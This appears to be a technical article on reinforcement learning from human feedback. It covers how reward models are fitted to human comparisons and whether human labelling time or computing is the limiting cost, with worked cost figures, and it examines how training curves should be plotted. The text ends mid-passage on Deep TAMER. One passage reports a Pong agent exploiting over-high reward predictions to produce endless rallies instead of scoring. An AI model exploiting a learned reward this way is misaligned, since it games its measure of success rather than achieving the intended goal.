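# Human labelling time as the limiting cost in learning rewards from human feedback

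## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second program learns to predict those judgements, and the system then trains on the predictions. Developers now use the method to shape chatbots' answers, but much of the groundwork comes from experiments with video games and simulated robots. Researchers often describe the time people spend judging as scarcer than computation. Testing that claim requires knowing which resources the method uses and at which stage, because the amounts do not rise and fall together.

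### Goals that are hard to write as a formula

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, and the environment (such as a game or a physics simulator) returns a new observation. An action and the observation that follows it make up one environment step. Each step comes with a number called the reward. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward.

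Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the reward. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as harder cases, where it is far from clear what function of a robot's sensors would work. One of the paper's demonstrations is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Anyone can tell a backflip from a fall, but defining a backflip in terms of joint angles and velocities is harder.

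A reward for a backflip can be written by hand, though. A footnote to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the same work, gives a formula that took two hours to write. It multiplies a term for backward roll by a factor that grows with the robot's height and a few other quantities. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than the one that learned from human judgements. Later, in *Text2Reward* (2023), Xie, Zhao and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write reward code from a plain-English description of the goal and a summary of the simulator's variables. Hopper then did a backflip in all 100 test runs, as judged by the researchers themselves from videos. A working formula for the same robot had been on the web for six years, so GPT-4's training data may have included one. The defensible claim is therefore only that, for some goals, recognising success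 is much quicker and more reliable than specifying it.

A person could teach an agent by demonstrating the behaviour, but few people can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip. A person could also watch the agent and give every reward, but Christiano and colleagues estimate that these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The backflip needed less, but according to OpenAI, the policy still went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, while a person gave less than one hour of evaluation (the post does not say how much of that time was spent judging and how much waiting). The solution is to have people judge a small sample of behaviour and to train a network, called the reward model, on their judgements so that it can predict how good any other stretch of behaviour is.

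### The loop

Christiano and colleagues ran the parts of their system in parallel, with each part feeding the next. The policy starts as a randomly initialised network, and its behaviour is aimless. It acts in the simulator while the software records the observations and actions.

The software cuts short clips of behaviour from that record, each lasting one to two seconds. Clips ran for 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks, or 15 to 60 environment steps depending on the task, and for 25 steps in the Atari games. People see only a small part of the record, so the software needs a rule for choosing which pairs of clips to show them. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions of the human's choice differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse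 than choosing at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) built directly on this system in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, but they found no gain from such a rule and went back to random choice.

Next a person sees the two clips and answers a query. A query is any single request for a judgement, and a comparison is a query that asks which of two behaviours is better. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reproduces a comparison screen with four buttons, for left, right, a tie and "can't tell". For the Atari games, contractors had written instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

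The recorded answer is the label. If the person picks a clip, the label puts all its weight on that clip. If they call a tie, the label splits the weight equally between the two clips. If they answer "can't tell", nothing is recorded, but the time they spent still counts towards the total labelling time, even though it gives the reward model no training data.

The software then refits the reward model to the stored labels. Next, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's prediction at every environment step in place of a game score. The software cuts new clips from the improved policy's behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

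People have to keep labelling while the policy trains. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected every label at the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. According to Leike and colleagues, this happens because the changing policy reaches situations that no person has judged. Some of the reward model's predictions for those situations are too high, and training pushes the policy towards them. Labels on the new behaviour correct these predictions. The labelling rate does not have to be constant. In these experiments, it was highest at the start and fell as training went on.

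### From choices to numbers

Training the policy requires a number at every step, so the choices recorded in the labels must be converted into scores. This is done with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for inferring scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Take two clips, A and B. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to each step, and adding these up over a clip gives the totals $R_A$ and $R_B$. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

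$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Suppose the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, which add up to 10.11. Dividing 7.39 by 10.11 gives about 0.73, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 73%.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two totals, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method from a statistician's perspective, that comparisons can never determine the absolute level of a reward. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them. The survey applies the same formula to chatbots, where a person compares two written answers to one prompt and each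 answer has a single reward.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the predicted probabilities match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the stored comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the weights in the label. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose A, 0 and 1 if the person chose B, and one half each for a tie. In the example above, a choice of A adds 0.31 to the loss, a choice of B adds 1.31, and a tie adds 0.81. The least a tie can add is 0.69, which happens when the two totals are equal.

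Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Each label pulls on the difference $R_A - R_B$ with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model had assigned to that answer. If the model had assigned A a probability of 0.73, a choice of A pulls with a strength of 0.27 and a choice of B with 0.73. An answer to which the model had already assigned a probability near one changes almost nothing, although the person may have needed just as long to give it.

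People also sometimes press the wrong button. Under the plain formula, a mistake on a pair with an obvious winner would produce a very large loss, and training would distort the reward model to fit it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Ibarz and colleagues write the correction as $0.9P + 0.05$, which changes the 73% in the example to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

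A comparison covers whole clips, so the reward model has to infer from many overlapping cases which steps deserved the credit. The comparison also doesn't record how much better the winner was. Ibarz and colleagues note that a reward of 10 against 11 yields the same label as 10 against 100, and that the reward model can learn the difference only if the training data happens to include other pairs that link the two cases through intermediate values.

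### What the loop uses up

Five quantities grow as the loop runs.

| Quantity | What it counts | Where the loop uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Actions, each with the observation that follows | While the policy acts in the simulator |
| Labels | Recorded answers | When a person answers a query with a choice or a tie |
| Human time | Time people spend giving feedback | While a person watches clips and decides, even if the answer is "can't tell" |
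| Computing time | Hours of processor use | In the simulator, in the choice of pairs, and in the training of both networks |
| Iterations | Complete rounds | Across the loop as a whole |

An agent takes far more environment steps than it receives labels. In the longest labelling schedule that Ibarz and colleagues used, an agent took 50 million steps and received 6,800 labels. Each label covers two 25-step clips, so the annotators judged at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience.

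The number of labels is a close but imperfect measure of human time, because some queries take longer to answer than others. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which covers robots that work alongside people, therefore treats the number of answers and the time per query as two ways of measuring the volume of feedback.

Iterations are the hardest of the five to define. An iteration is one round of collecting behaviour, collecting labels, updating the reward model and updating the policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the word in much the same sense for language models. Christiano and colleagues' original system had no iterations in this strict sense, because the policy kept training while people labelled. Ibarz and colleagues, however, described their loop as 500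 rounds, each with 100,000 environment steps.

That definition leaves the number of labels in a round to the experimenter. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, collected feedback every 100,000 steps on one simulated robot and every 250,000 steps on two others, and in their longer runs they treated the number of comparisons per iteration as a setting to tune. In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues varied the number within a single run. They collected 500 labels before the first iteration and spread the other 6,300 over the run at a falling rate. Their formula gives roughly 50 labels in the first iteration and about 5 in the last.

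Those figures hold for a synthetic annotator, a program that answers the queries in place of a person by looking up the true game score. It can answer at the end of every iteration. When Ibarz and colleagues used human contractors, new labels arrived about every six hours, and the machine completed some 12 iterations in that time. Most iterations therefore brought no new labels, though the reward model still trained again on the old ones.

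They also repeated the experiments with the whole labelling schedule cut to a half, a quarter and a sixth (1,133 labels), but kept the 500 iterations. At iteration 200, runs on the full and shortest schedules have each used 20 million environment steps, but the full-schedule run has used six times as many labels.

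## Why human time is said to be the limiting cost

Zhang and colleagues call human time "the main practical bottleneck" because people's time is expensive and the computational cost of updating the policy is "negligible" by comparison. They therefore plot their agents' performance against human time rather than the number of iterations.

In the paragraph, Zhang and colleagues say that labelling is expensive and that computing is cheap by comparison, but they give no prices. Their argument also needs the unstated premise that the agent would do better if people spent more time on it. If people already spent enough time on it, paying for more would achieve nothing, however expensive that time was.

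The word "bottleneck" can also refer to several problems. Labels may cost more money than computing, they may take longer to obtain than training takes, or too few people may have the time or skill to supply many more of them, whatever the budget. Zhang and colleagues combine at least the first two when they call labelling "expensive and time consuming", but either can occur without the other. Unpaid volunteers may take weeks to provide labels, while a specialist on call answers at once but may charge more than the whole computing bill.

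### What it means for a cost to bind

An input is binding if a little more of it would improve the result. Labelling and computing can both be binding at the same time, so calling one of them *the* limiting cost requires a way to compare them.

Let $P(T, G)$ be the performance of the trained policy after $T$ hours of human time and $G$ hours of machine time. An hour of human time costs $w$ dollars and a machine hour costs $p$. The derivative $\partial P/\partial T$ is the rate at which performance improves with extra human time while machine time stays the same, and dividing it by $w$ gives the improvement per extra dollar. Human time is the binding cost when

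$$\frac{\partial P/\partial T}{w} > \frac{\partial P/\partial G}{p}$$

Suppose that labelling costs \$8 an hour and the machine costs \$1 an hour. One more hour of labelling would raise a game score by 32 points, and one more machine hour would raise it by 5. The experimenter should rent the machine for longer, because a dollar buys 5 points from the machine and only 4 from labelling. This holds even though an hour of labelling raises the score more than six times as much as a machine hour.

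The stated premises describe total spending, but the inequality depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Labelling could take 90% of a budget and still not be the limiting cost, if the reward model already predicts people's choices well enough and the policy just needs more training.

It is also slightly odd for one input to remain the limiting cost permanently. If each input brings diminishing returns, a laboratory gets the most from a fixed budget by moving money to whichever input gains more from an extra dollar, until the gains are equal. No single cost is then limiting. If human time remains the limiting cost year after year, either the laboratory spends too little on labels or something other than the wage limits the supply of labels, such as a shortage of qualified people.

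### Rewarding every step by hand

The argument that human time is expensive is strongest when people give every reward themselves. An Atari agent in these experiments takes 50 million environment steps, at about 15 steps per second of play. Watching all of it would take roughly 930 hours, or 23 40-hour weeks. At the US minimum wage of \$7.25 an hour, one run of one game would cost about \$6,700. Even this estimate is too low, because nobody can score 15 steps a second at normal playing speed.

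Comparisons reduce the total labelling time to a day or two of one person's work. The full schedule of 6,800 comparisons takes 5.7 to 9.4 hours at 3 to 5 seconds each. Ibarz and colleagues use a rate of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds per label, which gives about 9 hours.

Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a query. They used 700 queries for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and they put the human time at between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The upper figure is a little low, since 5,500 answers take 4.6 hours at 3 seconds each but 7.6 hours at 5 seconds. The totals appear to count only response time, leaving out the five minutes contractors first had to spend playing the game and any waiting when the server ran out of clips. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward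 Functions* (2021) assumes slower answers, counting 600 to 620 labels as about one hour, or roughly 6 seconds per label.

Christiano and colleagues also state that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. For the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons come to 0.55%. (The abstract on the conference's own website has "about 0.1%", which is too low for these runs.)

The size of the reduction in human feedback depends on whether it is measured in labels or in hours. Christiano and colleagues describe it as roughly three orders of magnitude. An Atari agent takes about 9,100 steps for every label it receives, which is closer to four orders of magnitude. Human time falls by a much smaller factor, about 185, from 930 hours of viewing to 5 hours of labelling, because a comparison takes several seconds and a step lasts only a fifteenth of a second.

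### The bill for one Atari run

Once a reward model has cut labelling to a few hours, computing is no longer obviously cheap by comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimate both costs in the preprint of their paper. They rented a virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card for about \$700 a month. Training took about a day, so computing cost about \$25. They equate 5,000 labels with roughly 5 hours of work, or about \$36 at the US minimum wage.

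On these figures, labour makes up 59% of a \$61 bill, and the other 41% is not negligible. Christiano and colleagues concluded that they were "already hitting diminishing returns" on further reductions in the amount of feedback. The returns here are the money saved. The table below shows how the bill changes if a better method reaches the same performance with fewer labels and no extra computing.

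| Labels needed | Labour | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | \$36 | \$25 | \$61 |
| 2,500 | \$18 | \$25 | \$43 |
| 1,250 | \$9 | \$25 | \$34 |
| 625 | \$4.50 | \$25 | \$29.50 |

Halving the labels saves \$18, halving them again saves \$9, and no improvement in labelling can bring the total below \$25.

The comparison is fragile, though, mostly because it depends on the wage. At \$5 an hour, 5 hours of labelling would cost \$25, the same as the computing. At \$50 an hour, a specialist's labelling would cost \$250, ten times as much as the computing. Christiano and colleagues rightly restrict their conclusion to non-expert feedback. They answered the 900 queries for the backflip themselves, and a machine-learning researcher earns well above the minimum wage. The estimate also leaves out the cost of recruiting contractors, writing their instructions and repeating a failed run.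 It dates from 2017, so the \$25 and the \$36 are evidence about the balance then, not a guide to a budget today.

### Whether more labels would help

The unstated premise is that performance rises with human time. Christiano and colleagues tested something close to this by varying the number of labels from a synthetic annotator. On the simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 labels nearly matched one trained on the true reward, and an agent trained with 1,400 labels did slightly better. The extra 700 labels would have taken a person 35 to 58 minutes, and they did improve performance, but the agent had little left to gain.

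Results for the Atari games are much less regular. The next table, from Ibarz and colleagues, lists their scores beside those of Christiano's team. The agents in both sets learned from comparisons alone. DQN and A3C are two reinforcement learning algorithms for training the policy.

| Game | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
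| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

With DQN, doubling the labels (about four and a half more hours of labelling at 750 labels an hour) raised the score in three games out of six. The score did not change in Pong and was lower in Beamrider and Q*bert. With A3C, the extra 2,200 labels helped in Q*bert and Seaquest and made no difference in the other games. Each score averages about three runs, so some of these differences will be noise. Still, a general shortage of labels should produce a more consistent pattern.

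The choice of algorithm often affected scores more than the number of labels did. In Enduro, A3C scored 0 with either number of labels, while DQN scored at least 1,400. In Beamrider, A3C scored higher. The two research teams' systems differed in other details, so the algorithm may not explain the whole gap. Still, for these games, an hour spent on the training code could easily have helped more than an hour of labelling.

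In some games, neither more labels nor more computing would have helped. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye from comparisons alone. Both games require long exploration before anything good happens. If an agent never gets anywhere, its clips are all equally uneventful, and comparing them gives the reward model almost no information. The agents improved only after expert players supplied demonstrations.

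### Waiting for people and waiting for machines

In these experiments, computation usually took longer than labelling, though even cheap labelling can delay an experiment if it is slow. The Atari run above needed about a day of training and 5 hours of labelling. When Ibarz and colleagues used human contractors, 12 iterations took about six hours. At that pace, all 500 iterations would take about 250 hours, or more than ten days. The labelling took about 9 hours, less than 4% of that.

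At the rental price that Christiano and colleagues paid, a little under \$1 an hour, those 250 hours would cost about \$240, while 9 hours of labelling at the minimum wage would cost about \$66. The two teams may not have used the same hardware, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a longer training run can make computing cost more than labelling.

Policy training also takes most of the time in some later work on robots, though changing a single training setting can make another stage the slowest. In *DAPPER* (2025), a method for teaching robots skills with fewer queries, policy training took 12 to 13 minutes of a 13-to-14-minute iteration, while updating the reward took a few seconds. When the experimenters cut policy training in the baseline system from 300 learning steps per iteration to 30, the total time fell to roughly 40% of its original length. At 10 steps, collecting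 queries took up most of each iteration, the system needed more iterations to converge, and the total time increased.

Slow or irregular labelling can hurt results even when training never pauses to wait for labels. Christiano and colleagues found that in most Atari games, human labels did about as well as synthetic labels generated by a program, or slightly worse. The human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, which would make 5,500 human labels worth 3,300 synthetic ones. They suggest this may be because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others labelling the same run, or worked at an uneven pace, which can concentrate labels on a narrow part of the agent's experience. If the uneven pace is to blame, a better schedule would improve the results without more human time.

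### When the robot is the slow part

Everything so far takes place in simulators, where gathering experience takes only processor time. A physical robot cannot run faster than real time, it wears out, and running 16 copies in parallel requires 16 robots.

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, studied this case with a method that, unusually, uses human comparisons only to guide exploration. A person sees two situations and picks the one closer to the goal. A network trained on the answers estimates how far any situation is from the goal, and the software uses these estimates to choose promising places for the robot to explore from. The policy learns from the robot's own movements, with each place the robot reached treated as though it had been the goal all along. A wrong label therefore slows the search without teaching the policy a wrong aim, so the results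 carry over only loosely to systems where the reward model trains the policy directly.

Torne and colleagues tested the tradeoff between labels and experience in a simulated floor plan where the agent has to pass through four rooms. A synthetic annotator answered queries after every episode, or after every 15, 100 or 500 episodes. Each episode lasts up to 50 steps, so the longest interval is up to 25,000 steps. Frequent queries let the agent succeed in fewer steps but required more labels than rare queries did.

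Which end of this range is better depends on how fast the agent can practise. Torne and colleagues suggest using fewer labels in simulation, where practice is very fast. On a real robot, they suggest having people label more often to reduce the number of rollouts (attempts at the task), which they describe as "usually the bottleneck".

They also varied how many labels the annotator gave in each query session. Sessions of 5, 20 and 100 labels all led to success after a similar number of steps, and only sessions with a single label did much worse. In this task, labels beyond the fifth in a session added almost no benefit, though each would have taken a person as long to give as the first.

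Torne and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, each with one annotator and five initial demonstrations. Picking up and placing objects took around 130 labels over 20 hours of robot training (about 30 hours according to their appendix). Drawing the letter U took 150 labels over 6 hours. In a separate experiment with a simulated kitchen, people gave 30 labels in under 2 minutes on average. At that pace, the labelling for each robot task would take 10 minutes or less. This estimate leaves out the demonstrations and any time spent watching the robot, and an annotator who must be available on and off for 20 hours commits more time than the labelling itself takes. Even so, most of the time on the real arm went into moving the robot rather than labelling.

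The inequality needs a third term to cover this. If $E$ is the number of environment steps and each one costs $q$ dollars, then $(\partial P/\partial E)/q$ is the improvement per extra dollar of experience. In a simulator, $q$ is a tiny fraction of a cent and can be counted as part of the computing cost. On a robot, $q$ includes wear and hours of use, and human time is the limiting cost only if an extra dollar spent on it also brings more improvement than an extra dollar of experience.

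### Whether the supply of labels can grow

For easy judgements, the supply of labels does not seem to be a hard limit, because more people can be recruited to give them. Torne and colleagues recruited 109 people in 13 countries to label the kitchen task on their phones or computers, at any time of day. Together they gave 2,678 labels, about 3 hours of work at the pace above. Agents trained on these labels did better than agents trained on synthetic ones. The experiment shows that many untrained people can share the work, but because the participants were unpaid acquaintances of the research team, it doesn't establish what a much larger supply would cost.

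Even a large group of annotators cannot give all the labels on the first day, because the policy's later behaviour does not exist yet. A hundred annotators can finish one round of labelling in a hundredth of the time one annotator would need, but they must then wait for the policy to produce new behaviour before starting the next round.

Computing can also replace some labels, which reduces the human time needed. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), the agent requests a reward label only when it expects the label to be informative enough. Raising the threshold meant fewer labels but more episodes, and in the easier tasks less than a tenth of the labels were enough for the same performance. In a large simulated maze in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), a method that carefully selects what to label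 reached 90% of the return available with full feedback. It used about 30 times fewer labels than uniform selection and about 20 times more computing.

Whether the careful method saves money depends on how the original cost was split between labels and computing. Suppose that under uniform selection labels cost $L$ dollars and computing costs $C$ dollars. The careful method costs $L/30 + 20C$, which is less than $L + C$ only if $L$ is more than about 19.7 times $C$. In the Atari run, labels cost \$36 and computing cost \$25, so the same ratios would raise the total from \$61 to about \$501.

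### The conditions under which the claim holds

A study can have good reason to report results against human time even when computing costs are not negligible. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) puts feedback time on the horizontal axis because the methods it compares use queries that take different amounts of time to answer. But a plot against human time is equivalent to a plot against total cost only when the other costs are small or equal across the methods.

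The stronger claim, that human time is the limiting cost, applies best when the agent learns in a fast simulator. The experimenter can then let the agent practise at very little expense until further practice stops helping, which leaves only the reward to improve. This is often not possible on a physical robot.

Human time is the limiting cost only if annotators are also expensive relative to machines. In 2017, unskilled work at the minimum wage cost about as much as a day on one graphics card. Judgements that need a doctor or an engineer would make human time a much larger share of the total cost, while larger networks and longer training runs make it a smaller one. Language models raise both costs, since the judgements can be slow and difficult and the training is expensive.

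Human feedback helps only if the agent reaches situations worth judging and its learning algorithm can turn a better reward into better behaviour. Each condition failed in some Atari games.

If people with the right skill are scarce, their time can limit an experiment even when their total wages are small. A larger budget cannot buy more of their time, so the hourly wage understates what an hour is worth to the experiment. The Atari and robot experiments offer little evidence on this case, because nearly anyone can tell whether a simulated robot has fallen over.

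## What a training curve can be plotted against

A training curve shows how an agent's performance changes during training. The vertical axis usually gives the score or success rate, and the horizontal axis can give any quantity that grows during the run. Two runs compared at the same horizontal position have used equal amounts of that quantity, but perhaps very different amounts of everything else.

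Suppose two runs, A and B, train the same simulated robot to the same score. Run A takes 10 iterations of 90 queries each, at 4 seconds per answer. Run B takes 30 iterations of 10 queries each, but its queries are harder and take 6 seconds to answer. In both runs, every iteration includes 100,000 environment steps, which take the machine 12 minutes while the annotator waits. The annotator earns \$15 an hour, and the machine costs \$1 an hour throughout the run.

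| Used to reach the same score | Run A | Run B | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 10 | 30 | A |
| Environment steps | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | A |
| Labels | 900 | 300 | B |
| Answering time | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | B |
| Elapsed time | 3 hours | 6.5 hours | A |
| Money, with pay for answering only | \$18 | \$14 | B |
| Money, with pay for waiting too | \$48 | \$104 | A |

Every row describes the same two runs. Even the cheaper run depends on the annotator's contract.

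### What each axis holds fixed

A plot against iterations compares runs after the same number of iterations. It shows how much the agent gains per iteration, which helps when debugging one method with fixed settings. It is a poor way to compare methods that use different numbers of queries per iteration. If one run needs a third as many iterations as another, but its annotator answers nine times as many queries in each, it uses three times as many queries in total.

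Plotting against environment steps compares methods after equal amounts of practice. It shows how long a robot must practise, but not how often a person had to judge it. Researchers often use this axis even when they aim to save human effort. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on earlier tasks so that it could adapt to a new one after few comparisons. They followed earlier work in plotting their main results against environment steps, because this axis shows where each method ends up after labelling stops and can include an agent trained on the true reward, which needs no labels. Their appendix plots the same results against the amount of feedback. The overall trends are the same, but the curves end before the policies have finished learning.

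Each plot also comes with the total number of queries, so a reader can compare finished runs at equal feedback. The same comparison works partway through training only if the runs received their labels on the same schedule.

Plotting a training curve against labels compares methods at the same number of recorded answers and shows how many judgements each method needs. It doesn't show how long each judgement took or how much computing was used. Run B saved 600 labels by running two million extra environment steps, which a plot against labels would not show.

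Answering time is the total time people spend on queries. It measures how much human attention a method requires, but excludes time spent waiting. Elapsed time runs from the start of the experiment to the end. It measures how long the experimenter has to wait for the result, but not how many people and machines were working at once.

Plotting a training curve against total cost in dollars puts human labour, machine time and robot time on one scale, which is the right axis for someone choosing what to buy. However, the curve goes out of date when prices change, and another laboratory may pay different prices. Researchers who report labelling hours and machine time separately let readers apply their own prices.

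### When a label count is enough

If a run uses $n$ labels and an answer takes $s$ seconds on average, the answering time is $T = ns$. For two runs,

$$\frac{T_A}{T_B} = \frac{n_A}{n_B} \times \frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

When both runs have the same $s$, the second fraction is one, and a plot against answering time has the same shape as a plot against labels. Assuming equal $s$ is reasonable if both methods use the same type of query, of similar difficulty, on the same interface. In the example, Run A uses three times as many labels as Run B, so Run B takes less answering time unless its queries take at least three times as long as Run A's, or 12 seconds each. At 15 seconds each, Run B's 300 answers would take 75 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for Run A.

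Different types of query can take different amounts of time to answer. Differences in difficulty are easier to overlook, because two methods can use the same question but choose very different clips. Hejna and Sadigh found that when pairs were chosen because the reward models disagreed about them, the two clips often looked identical to people, so they added a button for skipping a query and chose more of the pairs at random. A ten-second comparison of two nearly identical clips adds one label to the count, the same as a two-second comparison in which a fall is easy to spot.

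Researchers also count feedback differently. Hejna and Sadigh included skipped queries in the total, while others count only the answers they can use. Two papers can therefore both report 100 pieces of feedback after different numbers of queries.

### How PEBBLE and B-Pref count feedback

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) presents a method designed to learn from fewer comparisons. The agent first seeks out unfamiliar situations without any reward, so that the first clips a person sees are varied enough to judge. Whenever the reward model changes, the software recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience, so the policy can keep learning from old behaviour.

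PEBBLE plots its learning curves against environment steps, with a fixed query budget for each curve. A footnote defines one piece of feedback as one preference query. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 queries, and with 1,400 it matched an agent trained on the true reward. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method received 1,400 or 2,100 queries and did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward. The curves include PEBBLE's 10,000 steps of initial exploration, which would not appear if the axis counted labels.

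A synthetic annotator supplied those answers, but the researchers also trained some agents themselves, using one-second clips. They taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 queries and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They reported that no experiment took more than an hour of human time. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 200 answers take 10 to 17 minutes, so the hour is either a loose upper limit or includes time spent on other tasks.

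The same year, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark for comparing methods of this kind, with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The walking score is the agent's return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the arm score is the success rate. To measure how efficiently a method uses feedback, they vary the maximum number of queries and compare the scores.

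B-Pref uses synthetic annotators because collecting human answers for every candidate method would take too long. To make them less perfect than usual, it has settings that let an annotator choose partly at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, declare a tie, skip a pair in which nothing good happens, or give the wrong answer 10% of the time, but it has no setting for how long an answer takes.

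This hides how much human time large query budgets take. B-Pref allows up to 2,000 queries for the walking tasks and up to 20,000 for the arm. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 20,000 answers would take a person 17 to 28 hours.

Plotting against the number of queries can also favour methods that select pairs that are hard to judge. On the four-legged walking task, choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty gave better results than random choice at the same number of queries. When the annotator could declare ties, the uncertain pairs also produced more of them. If people need longer to judge such pairs, as Hejna and Sadigh's experience suggests, some of that advantage would disappear if results were plotted against labelling time, but B-Pref cannot be used to measure how much.

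Researchers still count labels, as in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026). Because that paper introduces a method, it is only indirect evidence of what benchmarks now record.

### Which seconds to count

A figure for human time is hard to interpret unless the researchers state what they counted. Researchers use at least three totals, each of which includes more than the one before.

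| Activity | Answering time | Session time | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching clips and choosing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Studying a query, then skipping it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting for the next query | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks during the session | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction and practice | No | No | Yes |
| Checking other people's answers | No | No | Yes |

Researchers should measure answering time from when the whole query appears until the person submits an answer, as Zhang and colleagues did with their own interface. Starting earlier would include loading time, while starting only after the clips had played would leave out viewing time. If someone walks away in the middle of a query, the recorded time will be far too long, so researchers also need a rule for pauses. They should choose the cut-off before looking at the results, because a low one could also remove the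 hardest queries.

Every total should include skipped queries, answers that researchers later discard, and repeated answers to the same query. If five people judge the same pair and the majority decides the label, that label counts as five answers.

Instruction takes up the largest share of human time when there are few queries. The Atari contractors' five minutes of play are negligible compared with the time needed to give 5,500 answers. But 36 answers at 5 seconds each take three minutes, so the same five-minute introduction would take longer than the labelling. A method that needs very few labels can therefore save less human time than its label count suggests.

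Whether to count the time an annotator spends waiting depends on what else they can do during it. If they must stay at the screen until the next batch arrives, they give up the whole session, even if the researchers pay only for answers. They lose little time if they can switch to another experiment.

The time a person spends answering queries can be hard to separate from training time after an experiment. In Hejna and Sadigh's experiments, an expert user trained four policies in parallel on one computer, two with PEBBLE and two with the new method. The software prompted the user for feedback at intervals during training. Hejna and Sadigh reported the time until the user had answered every query, and stated that they could not fully separate answering from training.

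| Task | Queries per policy | Queries for four policies | Session time | Session time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | 36 | 144 | about 22 minutes | 9.2 seconds |
| Reacher | 48 | 192 | about 28 minutes | 8.8 seconds |
| Window Close | 64 | 256 | about 45 minutes | 10.5 seconds |
| Door Close | 100 | 400 | about 60 minutes | 9.0 seconds |

The last column gives the session length divided by the total number of queries in the session. The session includes waiting time, so these figures are upper limits on the average answering time, which could be much lower. Dividing the session length by the queries for a single policy would give 35 to 42 seconds, which is four times too high.

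Running the policies in parallel made good use of the waiting time, but it mixed the two methods in one session. In the harder environments, the user skipped fewer queries and answered more accurately with the new method. The user may well have answered faster too, but the single session time covers both methods, so it can't be used to compare their speed.

### When a person watches live

Some methods have no separate queries to time. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play the Atari game Bowling and rated its behaviour as it played. A neural network learned to predict the ratings, and the agent chose the action with the highest predicted rating. After 15 minutes of human feedback, it played better than people. The researchers report that other deep reinforcement learning methods scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270, even after days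 of training.

People react with a delay, so the software has to work out which behaviour a rating refers to. Warnell and colleagues assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds. Suppose the agent was in some situation from time $t_s$ to time $t_e$, and the rating arrived at time $t_f$. The weight that links the rating to that situation is

$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f(t)\,dt$$

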